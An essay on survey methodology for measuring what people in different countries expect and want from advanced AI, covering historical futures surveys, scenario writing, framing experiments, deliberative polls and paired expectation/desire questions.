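# Surveying What People in Different Countries Want from Advanced AI

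## The difference between expected and desired futures

Surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) can ask people which future they expect or which future they want, and the answers often differ. For example, a respondent might think AI systems will probably run most of the economy by the time she retires, deciding what firms produce and whom they hire, but not want that to happen. If asked "Will AI mostly help or harm people?", she might answer "harm" because she predicts that people will end up poorer, or because she objects to an economy that no human runs, even if she predicts that everyone will get richer. She might also answer "help" because she expects incomes to rise, and the survey would then not record her objection.

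Her neighbour expects AI to remain a weak tool, useful mainly for spam, but would welcome a fully automated economy. He also answers "harm". The pollster has two identical answers from people who disagree about both what will happen and what should happen. No later analysis can distinguish them, because the survey question did not measure expectations and desires separately.

An *expected future* is one a respondent thinks likely, and a *desired future* is one they would choose. A future can be either without being the other. People can also hold views about a *trajectory*, the course of AI development over time, including its pace, who controls it and where it leads. Two people may want the same destination but disagree about how fast to get there. Answers also depend on which AI respondents have in mind, and if a pollster just writes "AI", some will be thinking of a chatbot. *Advanced AI*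 matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, while *superintelligence* is far beyond people at nearly all of it, and someone could easily want the first without the second.

Developers might use data on desired futures to choose an *alignment target*, the values, rules or preferences they train an AI system to follow. Governments might use it in *governance*, the laws, standards and institutions through which they steer how people build and use AI. Data on expected futures is a poor substitute for either purpose. If most people in a country expect AI to bring mass surveillance, that is a reason to prepare for surveillance but not to build it.

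### Four kinds of question

Polls about AI tend to mix forecasts, feelings, policy preferences and desired futures, often on the same page and sometimes in the same sentence.

A forecast question is the easiest kind to write without mixing in what people want. In *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of the US public by the AI governance research group GovAI, respondents gave the probability that such intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey defined it as machines able to do almost all tasks that matter to today's economy better than the median human, and told respondents to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. Someone who dreads such machines and someone who longs for them can both answer 60%. The question does not encourage wishful thinking, though it may still affect the answers.

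Answers about feelings are harder to interpret, because a feeling depends on both how likely a person thinks an outcome is and how bad she thinks it would be, and the pollster can't learn either from the answer alone. A respondent who reports being worried about AI may have in mind a disaster she thinks improbable or a nuisance she thinks certain. One who reports being calm may welcome superintelligence or may not believe in it.

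Policy preferences concern what governments or companies should do. For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks, polled 2,000 US adults and found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. Inferring a desired future from such an answer requires an assumption about what the respondent thinks the policy would do. Someone who wants superintelligence may support strict rules because she thinks they are the only way to get a safe one, while someone who wants no superintelligence at all may oppose a national ban because he expects another country to build it anyway.

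In questions about desired futures, respondents have to set likelihood aside and choose what they want. Pollsters have usually used the word "hope" in these questions, which causes problems. *Long-term Future Expectations and Collective Hope* defines hope as a wish that the person believes is possible, though not necessarily probable. Under that definition, people's hopes exclude anything they think is impossible, even if they would choose it. Other researchers use "hope" to mean something close to a forecast. Gulyas (2013), in *Hopes and fears*, adopts a definition of hope as "positive future expectations", then charts "hopes" and "fears" by region using a Gallup International poll that asked whether people thought 2012 would be better or worse than 2011. Someone who wanted a good year but expected a bad one would be counted under "fears". A survey with "hope" in its name may therefore not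 measure wishes at all, and the only way to find out is to read the question wording.

### Possible, probable and preferable

The distinction between expected and desired futures is much older than polling about AI. Researchers in futures studies, the academic field that examines how the future might go, have long distinguished what could happen, what is likely to happen and what people would like to happen. Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures Studies*, defines the field as the systematic study of "possible, probable and preferable futures" and cites, among others, Roy Amara, who wrote on the field's definitions and boundaries in 1981. The Voroscope's *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* explains that people in the field write "futures" in the plural because their central idea is that many alternative futures exist.

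Gaston Berger had similar ideas before Amara. In France in the 1950s he developed *prospective*, an approach that *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* contrasts with forecasting. Forecasters make probabilistic statements about what will come, whereas people who practise *prospective* study the past to choose the most desirable of the possible and probable futures.

Probable futures correspond roughly to what a survey records as expected futures, and preferable futures to what it records as desired futures. Possible futures are easier to overlook. Respondents can only want a future that they have thought of or that the survey describes. Few people have a worked-out list of outcomes for advanced AI, so the survey's designers supply most of the possibilities, usually as *scenarios*, which are written descriptions of possible futures that respondents judge.

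### Cantril's hopes and fears

For *The Pattern of Human Concerns* (1965), the American psychologist and pollster Hadley Cantril had interviewers in 14 countries ask people to describe the future in their own words. Richard Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) reproduces the procedure. The interviewer first asked about the person's wishes and hopes, and how they pictured their life if everything turned out as well as it could. After the required follow-up, "Anything else?", the interviewer repeated these steps for the person's fears and worries and the worst life they could picture. The interviewer then showed them a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the best life they could imagine at the top and the worst at the bottom, and asked where they stood now. Cantril called this the Self-Anchoring Striving Scale because each respondent sets the two ends. His interviewers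 asked similar questions about hopes and fears for the country.

The first part measures desired futures, within the limits of the word "hope", and respondents did not have to rate how likely anything was. Cantril's team translated the questions into 26 languages, often by having one bilingual speaker translate them into the local language and another translate them back into English for comparison. The team then sorted the answers into categories. Economic hopes came up most often in nearly every country, and were mentioned by 65% of Americans, 90% of Nigerians and 95% of people in the Dominican Republic. Other categories varied widely. For example, 48% of Americans mentioned health, against 4% of Indians. An open question picks up what comes to mind first, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that few Indians wanted to be healthy. According to the archive record, Cantril's *Pattern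 of Human Concerns Data, 1957-1963* (2006), both Indian samples contained too few women and the Cuban sample was entirely urban.

Unlike the open questions, the ladder measures expectations. Respondents placed themselves and their nation on it in the past, present and future. The top rung stands for whatever the respondent hopes for, so if she puts her country on rung 7 in five years' time, she is forecasting how close it will come to her hopes. A researcher can learn from this whether she thinks things are moving towards what she wants, but not which of her particular hopes she thinks will come true.

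### The ten-nation study

Johan Galtung and his colleagues came closer to that. In the late 1960s, they gave largely the same questionnaire to people aged 15 to 40 in different countries. The project was published as *Images of the World in the Year 2000* (1976), edited by Helmut Ornauer, Håkan Wiberg, Andrzej Siciński and Galtung. The book's subtitle mentions ten nations, but its chapter of questions and totals, *The Year 2000 Questionnaire and the Marginals in 11 Nations* (Matthews and Ornauer, 1976), covers eleven.

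Boh and Galtung (2002), in *Predstave o svetu leta 2000, 1967*, document the Slovene part in full, including how the interviewers separated expectation from hope. In September 1967, 21 interviewers, mostly students, visited 600 people in and around Ljubljana. They read out twenty ways in which the country might change by 2000 and asked whether each would become more or less common. They then told respondents that those questions had been about "what you think will happen" and that the next ones would be about "what you hope will happen". Eight items followed, six of them repeated from the first list.

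A later block paired the two questions for each scientific advance. The interviewer asked whether science would make it possible by 2000, then whether the person would like science to do so.

| Advance by the year 2000 | Thought it would be possible (of 600) | Would like it to be possible (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Curing dangerous diseases such as cancer | 498 | 589 |
| Travelling to planets beyond the Moon | 367 | 467 |
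| Deciding a country's economic development in advance | 298 | 524 |
| Choosing a child's sex | 283 | 418 |
| Deciding the weather in advance | 239 | 503 |
| Organising the world so that there are no wars | 180 | 586 |
| Choosing the main features of a child's personality | 123 | 352 |

In every row, more people wanted the outcome than expected it. Almost everyone wanted science to end war, but fewer than a third thought it would. A pollster who had asked only what people expected would have badly underestimated how much they wanted most of these things.

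The opposite pattern, expecting something unwelcome, appears in the questions on social change. Of the 600 people surveyed, 293 expected attachment to families to weaken and 165 expected it to strengthen, while 408 hoped it would strengthen. The number who expected weaker attachment but hoped for stronger can't be calculated from these totals, but its limits can. If $a$ people out of $n$ give one answer and $b$ give another, at least $a+b-n$ must have given both. Here the minimum is $293+408-600=101$ people and the maximum is 293, so between 17% and 49% of the sample expected a change they did not want, like the woman who expects the AI-run economy and does not want it. Researchers can find the exact number only by matching each person's two answers, which is one reason to be wary of reports that give only separate totals for expectations and wishes.

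The archive's summary of the Slovene study states that expectation generally coincided with wish. On five of the six items for which interviewers asked about both expectations and hopes, the most common expectation was also the most common hope. The exception was family attachment. But large majorities also expected more crime, drug use, mental illness, divorce and unemployment, and the interviewers did not ask whether people hoped for these, presumably because the answer seemed obvious. If they had, the agreement would almost certainly have looked much weaker. How often people appear to expect what they want therefore depends heavily on which futures researchers include in both sets of questions.

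The same respondents also placed their country on a nine-rung ladder, at 4.95 on average for 1967 and 6.87 for the year 2000. They expected a much better country overall, despite more crime and more drugs. A single help-or-harm question would have shown their optimism but missed the problems they expected.

The interviews also give some early evidence of attitudes to machines. When asked what would be different in the year 2000, 241 people mentioned automation, mechanisation or technical progress, far more than gave any other specific answer. When asked for the best thing that could happen, most people named peace, and only 34 mentioned automation, leisure or less work. The researchers had a category for people whose worst fear was that machines would take over, but no one in the sample fell into it.

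Psychologists later developed a scale that measures both wishes and expectations. Sara Staats's Hope Index, which Gulyas describes, has 16 items, and people rate separately how much they wish for each one and how far they expect it. Staats defines hope as the interaction between the two ratings. A survey on AI needs the separate ratings, but combining them can hide the difference between what people want and what they expect. If the interaction is a simple product, a wish of 1 and an expectation of 5 give the same score as a wish of 5 and an expectation of 1, and the woman who dreads the AI-run economy is again grouped with her neighbour.

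### The 2017 survey for *Life 3.0*

Half a century after the Ljubljana interviews, the Future of Life Institute asked the public what kind of future with superintelligence they wanted. The survey accompanied *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist and institute co-founder Max Tegmark. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 participants.

Tegmark asked when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks. He separately asked, "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI", defining superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level. A person could therefore give an early date to the first question and still answer no to the second. Tegmark also asked whether the change would be a good thing, who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious, what a future civilisation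 should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. He wanted readers to stop asking only what will happen, "as if the future is predetermined", and to start with what they want.

For the last part he used 12 scenarios from the book, set over the coming millennia. In four, people live well alongside superintelligence: a libertarian utopia built on property rights, a benevolent AI dictator, a "protector god" that helps from hiding, and an "enslaved god" that humans confine and put to work. In the "gatekeeper" scenario, an AI does little except prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. In three darker scenarios, AIs conquer people, gently replace them as "descendants", or keep a few of them like zoo animals. The remaining four contain no superintelligence. One is an egalitarian utopia without property, and in the others a surveillance state bans superintelligence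 research, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself first.

Participants chose which of the 12 scenarios they preferred, but the published results include no matching question about likelihood. In this respect, the survey is less informative than the one from 1967. Hardly anyone would choose self-destruction or conquest, so for those scenarios it would be more useful to know how many people expect them.

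The bigger problem is that participants selected themselves. They found the website of an institute concerned with the risks of powerful technology, or took an interest in the book, and then decided to answer. *Image of the World in the Year 2000 (Great Britain)* (Galtung, Jenkins and Matthews, 1979) had only 1,000 British respondents, but they were chosen by two-stage random selection, which gives a basis for estimating what Britons of that age thought. A sample of volunteers gives no such basis, however large it is. The 14,866 answers describe the people who gave them, but cannot show how views differ between countries.

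## Writing the scenarios and testing the effect of wording

Respondents mostly judge futures that a survey's designers have written, so the designers' choices can change the answers. Designers have to decide whether to offer scenarios at all, how much detail to give, and whether to describe a finished world or how it comes about. They also need to test how much their wording affects the results.

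### End states and trajectories

Most of the 12 scenarios in *Life 3.0* are end states, in which the world has settled down and the respondent judges whether she would want to live in it. End states suit questions about values because she can say whether she wants AI systems to do all the work without having a view on which company builds them, or when. They also go out of date slowly, since they contain no claims about next year.

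The weakness of scenarios that describe only an outcome is that people may judge it by how they imagine it came about. One respondent reads about a world without private property and imagines that people voted for it, while another imagines soldiers taking his house. Their answers may differ even if they agree about property.

A trajectory describes the path AI development takes, which is closer to the decisions that governments and companies face, such as how fast to proceed and who should be in charge. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five such scenarios. In "Plateau", for example, AI developers run short of good training data, American investment stalls, and by 2027 smaller and cheaper models run on phones and laptops. Dated events make the story concrete, but people who read it after the dates have passed will compare it with what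 happened, and may reject the scenario for being wrong when the question was whether they would want it. Designers can avoid most of this by writing "over about ten years" instead of naming years, and by cutting any forecast the question doesn't need.

### Short statements and full narratives

A respondent can judge a short statement such as "AI systems do most paid work" in a few seconds, so a survey can include dozens of them. One survey, covered in the next section, used 71. Analysts also know fairly well what people agreed to, because each statement contains a single claim. But respondents have to imagine the rest of the scenario, including what people without jobs live on.

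A longer narrative fills those gaps, but its extra details can also influence people's answers in ways the designers didn't mean to test. Someone might dislike a three-page story about an AI-run hospital because of one sentence about its cameras.

Longer scenarios also make a survey more expensive and can reduce the number of usable responses. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 to read seven or eight pages and answer questions before and after, which took 38 minutes on average. They excluded 85 of 900 people for getting fewer than 7 of 9 comprehension questions right. This removed 19% of the people who read one text about language models, but only 4.5% of those who read one text about recommendation systems. If one scenario in a survey is harder to follow than another, excluding people this way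 will leave more patient or better-educated people to judge it, making the comparison between the two scenarios unfair.

A reasonable compromise for most surveys is a paragraph of around 100 words, with one or two questions to check that people have understood it.

### Fixed lists and scenarios built from dimensions

In the simplest format, people pick from a fixed list of scenarios. This is quick and gives everyone the same options. But the scenarios usually differ in many ways at once. If people prefer a world with a hidden, helpful AI to one with a benevolent AI dictator, the analyst can't tell whether they value freedom, privacy or not having to think about the AI.

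Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a few dimensions and building scenarios from them. The Centre for Future Generations uses two, pace and concentration. On pace, either AI-automated research leads rapidly to autonomous, general-purpose systems, or progress levels off and developers settle for narrower tools. On concentration, either a single actor dominates development or several compete.

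Two dimensions with two values each give four combinations, but the think tank has five scenarios with two endings each because it also considered other factors. It wrote them to help policymakers test their plans against different futures. Rich, varied stories suit that purpose but would work badly as survey questions. In one ending of "Plateau", the leading company's biggest training run disappoints, funding collapses, and by 2029 cheap AI tools are in wide and fairly peaceful use. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, hackers remove its safeguards, and ransomware hits shops and local governments. Nearly everyone would prefer the first ending, but the pollster would not know whether they liked slower progress or just disliked ransomware.

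The think tank's scenarios have the same problem with pace, because gradual progress in them also leads to weaker AI. A respondent may want advanced AI to arrive later without wanting it to be weaker. A survey designer could keep the two dimensions but have every scenario end with equally capable AI, by taking one sentence from each row below and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

| Dimension | One version | The other version |
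|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI systems became able to do most intellectual work over about 5 years. | AI systems became able to do most intellectual work over about 40 years. |
| Concentration | A single company controls the most capable systems. | Many competing companies have equally capable systems. |

With all four combinations, the analyst can see whether people mind a fast pace in general or only when a single company is in control. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five dimensions with three values each give $3^5 = 243$ scenarios, so researchers have to show each person a few at random, as in the conjoint experiments described in a later section.

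### Open questions and the missing positive futures

Designers can also write no scenarios and ask people to describe a future themselves, as Cantril's interviewers did and as Anthropic, an AI company, did in the interviews covered later. This keeps the designers' ideas out of the answers, but it limits the answers to what people can picture when asked. There is some evidence that people can picture bad AI futures much better than good ones.

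*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026, *AI & Society*) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers interviewed half in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, regardless of likelihood, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

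Students easily described negative futures, such as robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often by naming a film. One student's description of a distant negative future was simply "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. The students' descriptions of positive futures were shorter and vaguer, or stayed close to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Few students could name a film that showed a good future with AI.

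This was not because the students believed the films. Most thought them exaggerated and tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, while they thought a future of modest household convenience was achievable. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students lacked templates for good futures, and call this lack an "imagination gap".

The gap is a serious problem for a survey of desired futures, because a student who answers an open question with a dishwashing robot may want far more from advanced AI but have no picture of it to describe. Fixed scenarios don't entirely solve this. A one-line dystopia can remind people of a whole film, while a one-line utopia brings very little to mind, so designers probably need to give their positive scenarios more detail. The evidence comes from a small group of students in one city, and people elsewhere may have seen different films. The students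 in the later interviews also relied less on science fiction and more on their own use of AI, so the gap may be narrowing.

Giving people time, information and people to talk with can help them past it. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops held in summer 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The workshops were about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. After short talks and some practice with the technology, groups of four to seven chose to discuss education, public services or the arts, and looked at local news stories about AI projects that had worked or failed.

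Each group then started from a question such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" They wrote the direct consequences on sticky notes, then the consequences of those, up to four steps out. They voted on which were worth discussing and gave each separate ratings for likelihood and severity. After that, they agreed on an aim for society and worked out who would have to do what to reach it. Under the instructions, the aim did not have to involve AI.

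By the time people in these groups stated a wish, they had thought about its side effects, which hardly anyone does in a ten-minute survey. But the procedure also steered them. The opening question assumed that AI was already in place. Facilitators handed out cards about risks, to counter overly optimistic accounts, but no matching set about benefits. If the Budapest students are typical, people needed more help with the benefits. The results can also be too general to use as they stand. On one completed worksheet, the aim is to encourage AI in education while regulating it, which few people would oppose.

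Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that their workshop participants are representative of their countries. Workshops like these may be most useful before a survey, as a source of scenarios from people in several countries. Survey designers could then put those scenarios to large samples, instead of using only scenarios they came up with themselves.

### Rewriting a loaded scenario

Whatever its source, a scenario needs editing before respondents see it. Here is an invented one with several common faults:

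> By 2045, visionary companies have created superintelligence. It has freed people from the drudgery of work, cured most cancers and made everyone richer, while democratic oversight keeps it aligned with human values.

The easiest faults to fix are the *evaluative words*. "Visionary", "freed" and "drudgery" tell the respondent what to think. Writing that AI had "thrown people out of work" would be just as loaded, so the new version only mentions that they have no paid jobs:

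> By 2045, companies have created superintelligence. Most people no longer have paid jobs. Superintelligence has cured most cancers and made everyone richer, while democratic oversight keeps it aligned with human values.

The next problem is *bundled outcomes*. Nearly everyone in the Ljubljana survey wanted a cure for diseases such as cancer, and many respondents would accept this scenario for the cure alone. The designers can ask about cancer separately, or include the cure in every scenario so that it can't affect the choice between them. They shouldn't take out everything, though. If the text mentioned that people had no jobs but not that they had money, some respondents would assume mass poverty:

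> By 2045, companies have created superintelligence. Most people no longer have paid jobs, but everyone is richer than today. Democratic oversight keeps superintelligence aligned with human values.

Several *undefined terms* remain. Respondents may not know what superintelligence is, or may take "richer" to mean anything from a pay rise to a yacht. "Aligned with human values" is worse, because most people will assume that it means their own values. The designers have to replace each term with something a respondent could picture:

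> By 2045, companies run AI systems that are far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Most people no longer have paid jobs. They live on a government payment, which buys more than an average wage buys today. Parliament decides what the AI systems may do, and the systems follow its rules.

This is much clearer but still one-sided, because of the *missing costs*. The designers should add the ones that follow from the scenario itself. If AI systems do most of the work, people who like having a job will struggle to find one. If the systems are far better than people at intellectual work, politicians won't be able to check what they do. A war or a terrorist attack would not belong here, since nothing in the scenario leads to one. The final version reads:

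> By 2045, companies run AI systems that are far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Most people no longer have paid jobs. They live on a payment from the government, which buys more than an average wage buys today. People who want a paid job usually can't find one. Parliament decides what the AI systems may do, and the systems keep to its rules. But members of parliament can't check the systems' work themselves, and rely on other AI systems to do it.

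The result is less exciting than the original and more than twice as long. An optimist might still object that people will always find paid work looking after each other, and a pessimist that the systems won't keep to the rules for long. Both objections are forecasts, and the designers can answer them by telling respondents to suppose that the scenario has happened. If someone objects instead that the text makes this world sound better or worse than it would be, the designers should revise it. It helps to have at least one enthusiast and one opponent read each scenario before the survey starts.

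### Aird's proposal

In 2019, Michael Aird proposed a series of similar surveys when he applied to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He later shared an excerpt as *Preferences for the long-term future*. He labelled it an abandoned idea and wrote that he was unsure how useful it was, but it still makes a good checklist.

Aird's argument was that people who want to improve the long-term future need to know what to steer towards as well as what to avoid. Studying preferences might also expose futures that look fine at first glance but aren't, and a shared positive vision might help rivals cooperate. He made three demands of the surveys:

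- *Detailed scenarios.* Designers could summarise ones from existing books, including *Life 3.0*. People seem to recoil from descriptions that maximise one thing they value and leave out the rest. For example, a world described only as perfectly safe sounds like a padded cell, even to people who value safety. Aird also thought that people would find it easier to criticise a scenario than to invent an ideal one, which fits what happened in Budapest.
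- *Large, representative samples from several countries.* Earlier studies had mostly used small samples that differed greatly from the general population.
- *Built-in experiments.* Researchers should vary the framing, information and arguments that people receive, partly to find out how fragile their preferences are.

Meeting all of these at once is expensive. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid per reader, 1,000 people in each of ten countries would cost $165,000 before any other expense, and every extra version of a scenario requires its own readers.

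One of Aird's two worries was that the long-term future may be so unfamiliar that present preferences have no bearing on any scenario that could really happen. This is a strong objection to questions about the distant future, but a weaker one to questions about the next few decades. Aird also suggested asking about medium-term matters, such as the institutions that manage society's adaptation to more capable AI.

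The other worry was that present preferences may not deserve to be followed. They might rest on intuitions that make sense today but wouldn't in a radically different world. They might also reflect framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording or context rather than substance, or scope neglect, the tendency to ignore how large an outcome is. Researchers can measure the last two. To test for scope neglect, they could describe a world of ten billion happy people to half the sample and one of ten trillion to the other half, then compare the ratings. But no survey experiment can show whether an intuition that works today would still work in a very different world, so even a stable preference may be a poor guide.

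### Split wording

To test for a framing effect, researchers randomly give half the respondents one wording and half another, with the same facts in both. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the wording.

The difficulty is that this takes a lot of people. If shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two groups of $n$ respondents each accept the scenario, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about

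$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 500 people per version and shares near one half, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two versions is 6.2 percentage points. A pollster who splits a national sample of 1,000 between two wordings and finds "no significant effect" has ruled out only fairly large effects. Reducing the margin to 3 points requires more than 2,100 people per version.

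Hou and colleagues used split wording to test a common complaint about writing on AI, that it describes machines as if they were people. They ran the experiment online in the United States between January and May 2026, and 815 participants remained after the comprehension test. Apart from a smaller group described below, each participant read about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version had a sentence about how nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared the average change in the two groups:

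$$\hat\delta = (\bar Y_{\text{after}} - \bar Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{human-like}} - (\bar Y_{\text{after}} - \bar Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average answer. They then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. This lets researchers distinguish evidence that the wording makes no difference from a lack of evidence that it does. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference for 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers. Most questions were about beliefs and expectations. The questions closest to wishes asked whether people would prefer an AI system to a human doctor or teacher, and the evidence favoured no effect on those answers too.

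Another 97 participants rated AI's effect on society much less favourably after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37), but there was no clear evidence either way on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. The result on society is more reliable because participants answered the same question both times. For safety testing, they answered different questions before and after, in a fixed order, so some of the change may come from the questions.

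A designer can probably spend less time on whether to describe an AI system as "deciding" or "calculating" and more on which benefits and harms to include. Hou and colleagues point out that a single session can't show the effect of reading such language for years, and that their participants were all American English speakers.

### What a message test measures

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also varied content in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, but they wanted to find which messages would move people to press for AI regulation, a goal they support, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 people in the United States a set of 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions,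 each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18.

Jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk lowest. The test can't show whether Americans care more about losing their jobs than about extinction, because the answers mix what people want with what they expect. Someone may want above all to avoid extinction and still find the message about jobs more compelling if she thinks extinction is unlikely or doubts that a petition would prevent it. The low score also doesn't mean that people are indifferent to existential risk, since the paper cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

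Individual sentences also mattered. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Without it, people picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Similarly, a designer who represents each kind of future with a single scenario may end up measuring how much people like that one paragraph.

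### Repeated interviews and added arguments

Giving respondents different wordings of the same scenario shows whether a group's answers depend on the wording, but researchers have to ask a particular person again to find out whether that person's answer is firm.

The totals can hide a lot of switching. Suppose 60% of a sample prefer a gradual trajectory in March and 60% prefer it in April. If everyone answered at random with those odds, $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ would still give the same answer both times. If 80% actually do, the usual correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

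$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that nobody switched. The gap between interviews should be long enough for people to forget their first answer and short enough that not much happens in between, which is hard to guarantee with AI. The two rounds of interviews in Budapest can't serve as a test of this kind, because they involved different students.

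Researchers can also test how firm an answer is by immediately giving some respondents an argument against the scenario they chose, some an argument for it, and some an unrelated text, then asking the question again. If people drop a preference after reading one paragraph, it was probably not very firm, although they may have had a good reason to drop it.

People's survey answers can also change after a conversation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 people in the United States gave their views on policy proposals before and after talking to one of six AI chatbots. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, about 44% said the chatbot had changed their views, and their answers on proposals about how AI chatbots should behave moved by an average of 1.30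 points on a 0–10 scale.

That figure counts movement in either direction, and some of it is noise, since people rarely give the same number twice. But answers shifted significantly more among people who discussed the proposals than among those who talked about travel. If ten minutes with a chatbot can shift opinions about chatbots, which most respondents will have heard of, opinions about superintelligence are unlikely to be any firmer.

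### Deliberation before and after

A chatbot might change people's minds by informing them or by misleading them. To judge which, Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those from *deliberative polls*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then poll them again.

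On average, the chatbots moved opinion in a similar direction to the deliberative polls. But in the deliberative polls, answers also moved closer together. Their standard deviation fell by 0.13 points, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31. After the chatbot conversations, the spread of answers grew slightly and the gap between the parties did not shrink. How people's opinions change therefore depends partly on whom they talk to, and researchers who use a chatbot as a cheap substitute for deliberation may get a different result.

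Organisers have already held several deliberative polls about AI. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses events that include two forums run for Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Participants answered on a 0–10 scale before seeing any briefing material and again after the final session, and could choose "no opinion" both times. Without that option, someone who had never thought about the question might pick 5 at first, and if they later formed an opinion, it would look as if they had changed their mind.

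In one Meta forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered a poll before and after discussing how chatbots should behave, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes another forum, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in this second forum deliberated separately by country. If Nigerians change their minds more than Turks in such a forum, the cause might be the particular discussions they had.

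Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on the lab's November 2025 forum, where 503 people from India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In deliberation, though, they were open to some of these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents adapted to their culture, but preferred that the agent ask about it rather than guess from their location or language.

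Answers like these show that deliberation lets people attach conditions to what they want, where a single survey question might record only a yes or a no. Meta and the other companies involved had a stake in the results, although academics and nonprofit organisations checked the briefing materials. The subject was also product design, and people can say that an agent should ask before it spends their money without deciding what kind of world they want.

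A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group, since people may change their minds because of the news. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI. The lab compared them with people who had not taken part, 273 nationally and 67 in Colorado. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on a difference between participants and controls after the event would be about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Using each person's earlier answer would reduce the margin, but a moderate change of opinion in Colorado would still be hard to detect.

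*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses a further limit of deliberation. The second poll shows what the public would think if everyone had gone through the same process, but most people haven't. A government that acts on it may find that the actual public disagrees, so researchers should publish both sets of answers. Participants also still choose from options that someone else wrote. If a company controls the AI systems in every scenario, a weekend of discussion won't show how many people would rather nobody built them, unless the organisers let participants write their own scenarios.

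## Asking separately what people expect and what they want

For each finished scenario, a survey should ask the same people whether they think it will happen and whether they would choose it. The two questions should otherwise be as similar as possible. Hou and colleagues did this on a small scale when they asked people what they expected and what they preferred regarding AI and human doctors.

### Wording the pair

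These two questions would go with the scenario rewritten in the last section, in which AI systems do most intellectual work and people live on a government payment. Respondents can look back at the scenario while they answer.

> *Expected future.* How likely is it that the world will be like this by 2045? Please say what you think will happen, even if you would like something different.
>
> 0 (certain not to happen) to 10 (certain to happen), or "Don't know"

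> *Desired future.* Now leave aside how likely this is. Suppose everything in the description has come true by 2045. Would you choose this world, or one where AI systems are only about as capable as they are today?
>
> 0 (definitely the world with today's AI) to 10 (definitely the world described), or "Don't know"

Both questions refer to the same text and the same year, because small changes to either can greatly change people's answers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. If a pollster asks whether people expect the first outcome and whether they want the second, the answers can't be meaningfully compared.

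The most important word in the second question is "suppose." Without it, a respondent who doubts that the government would keep paying may reject the scenario because she pictures herself penniless. She would then be counted as not wanting this world, when she had rejected one where the payments stop. Her doubt belongs in her answer about likelihood.

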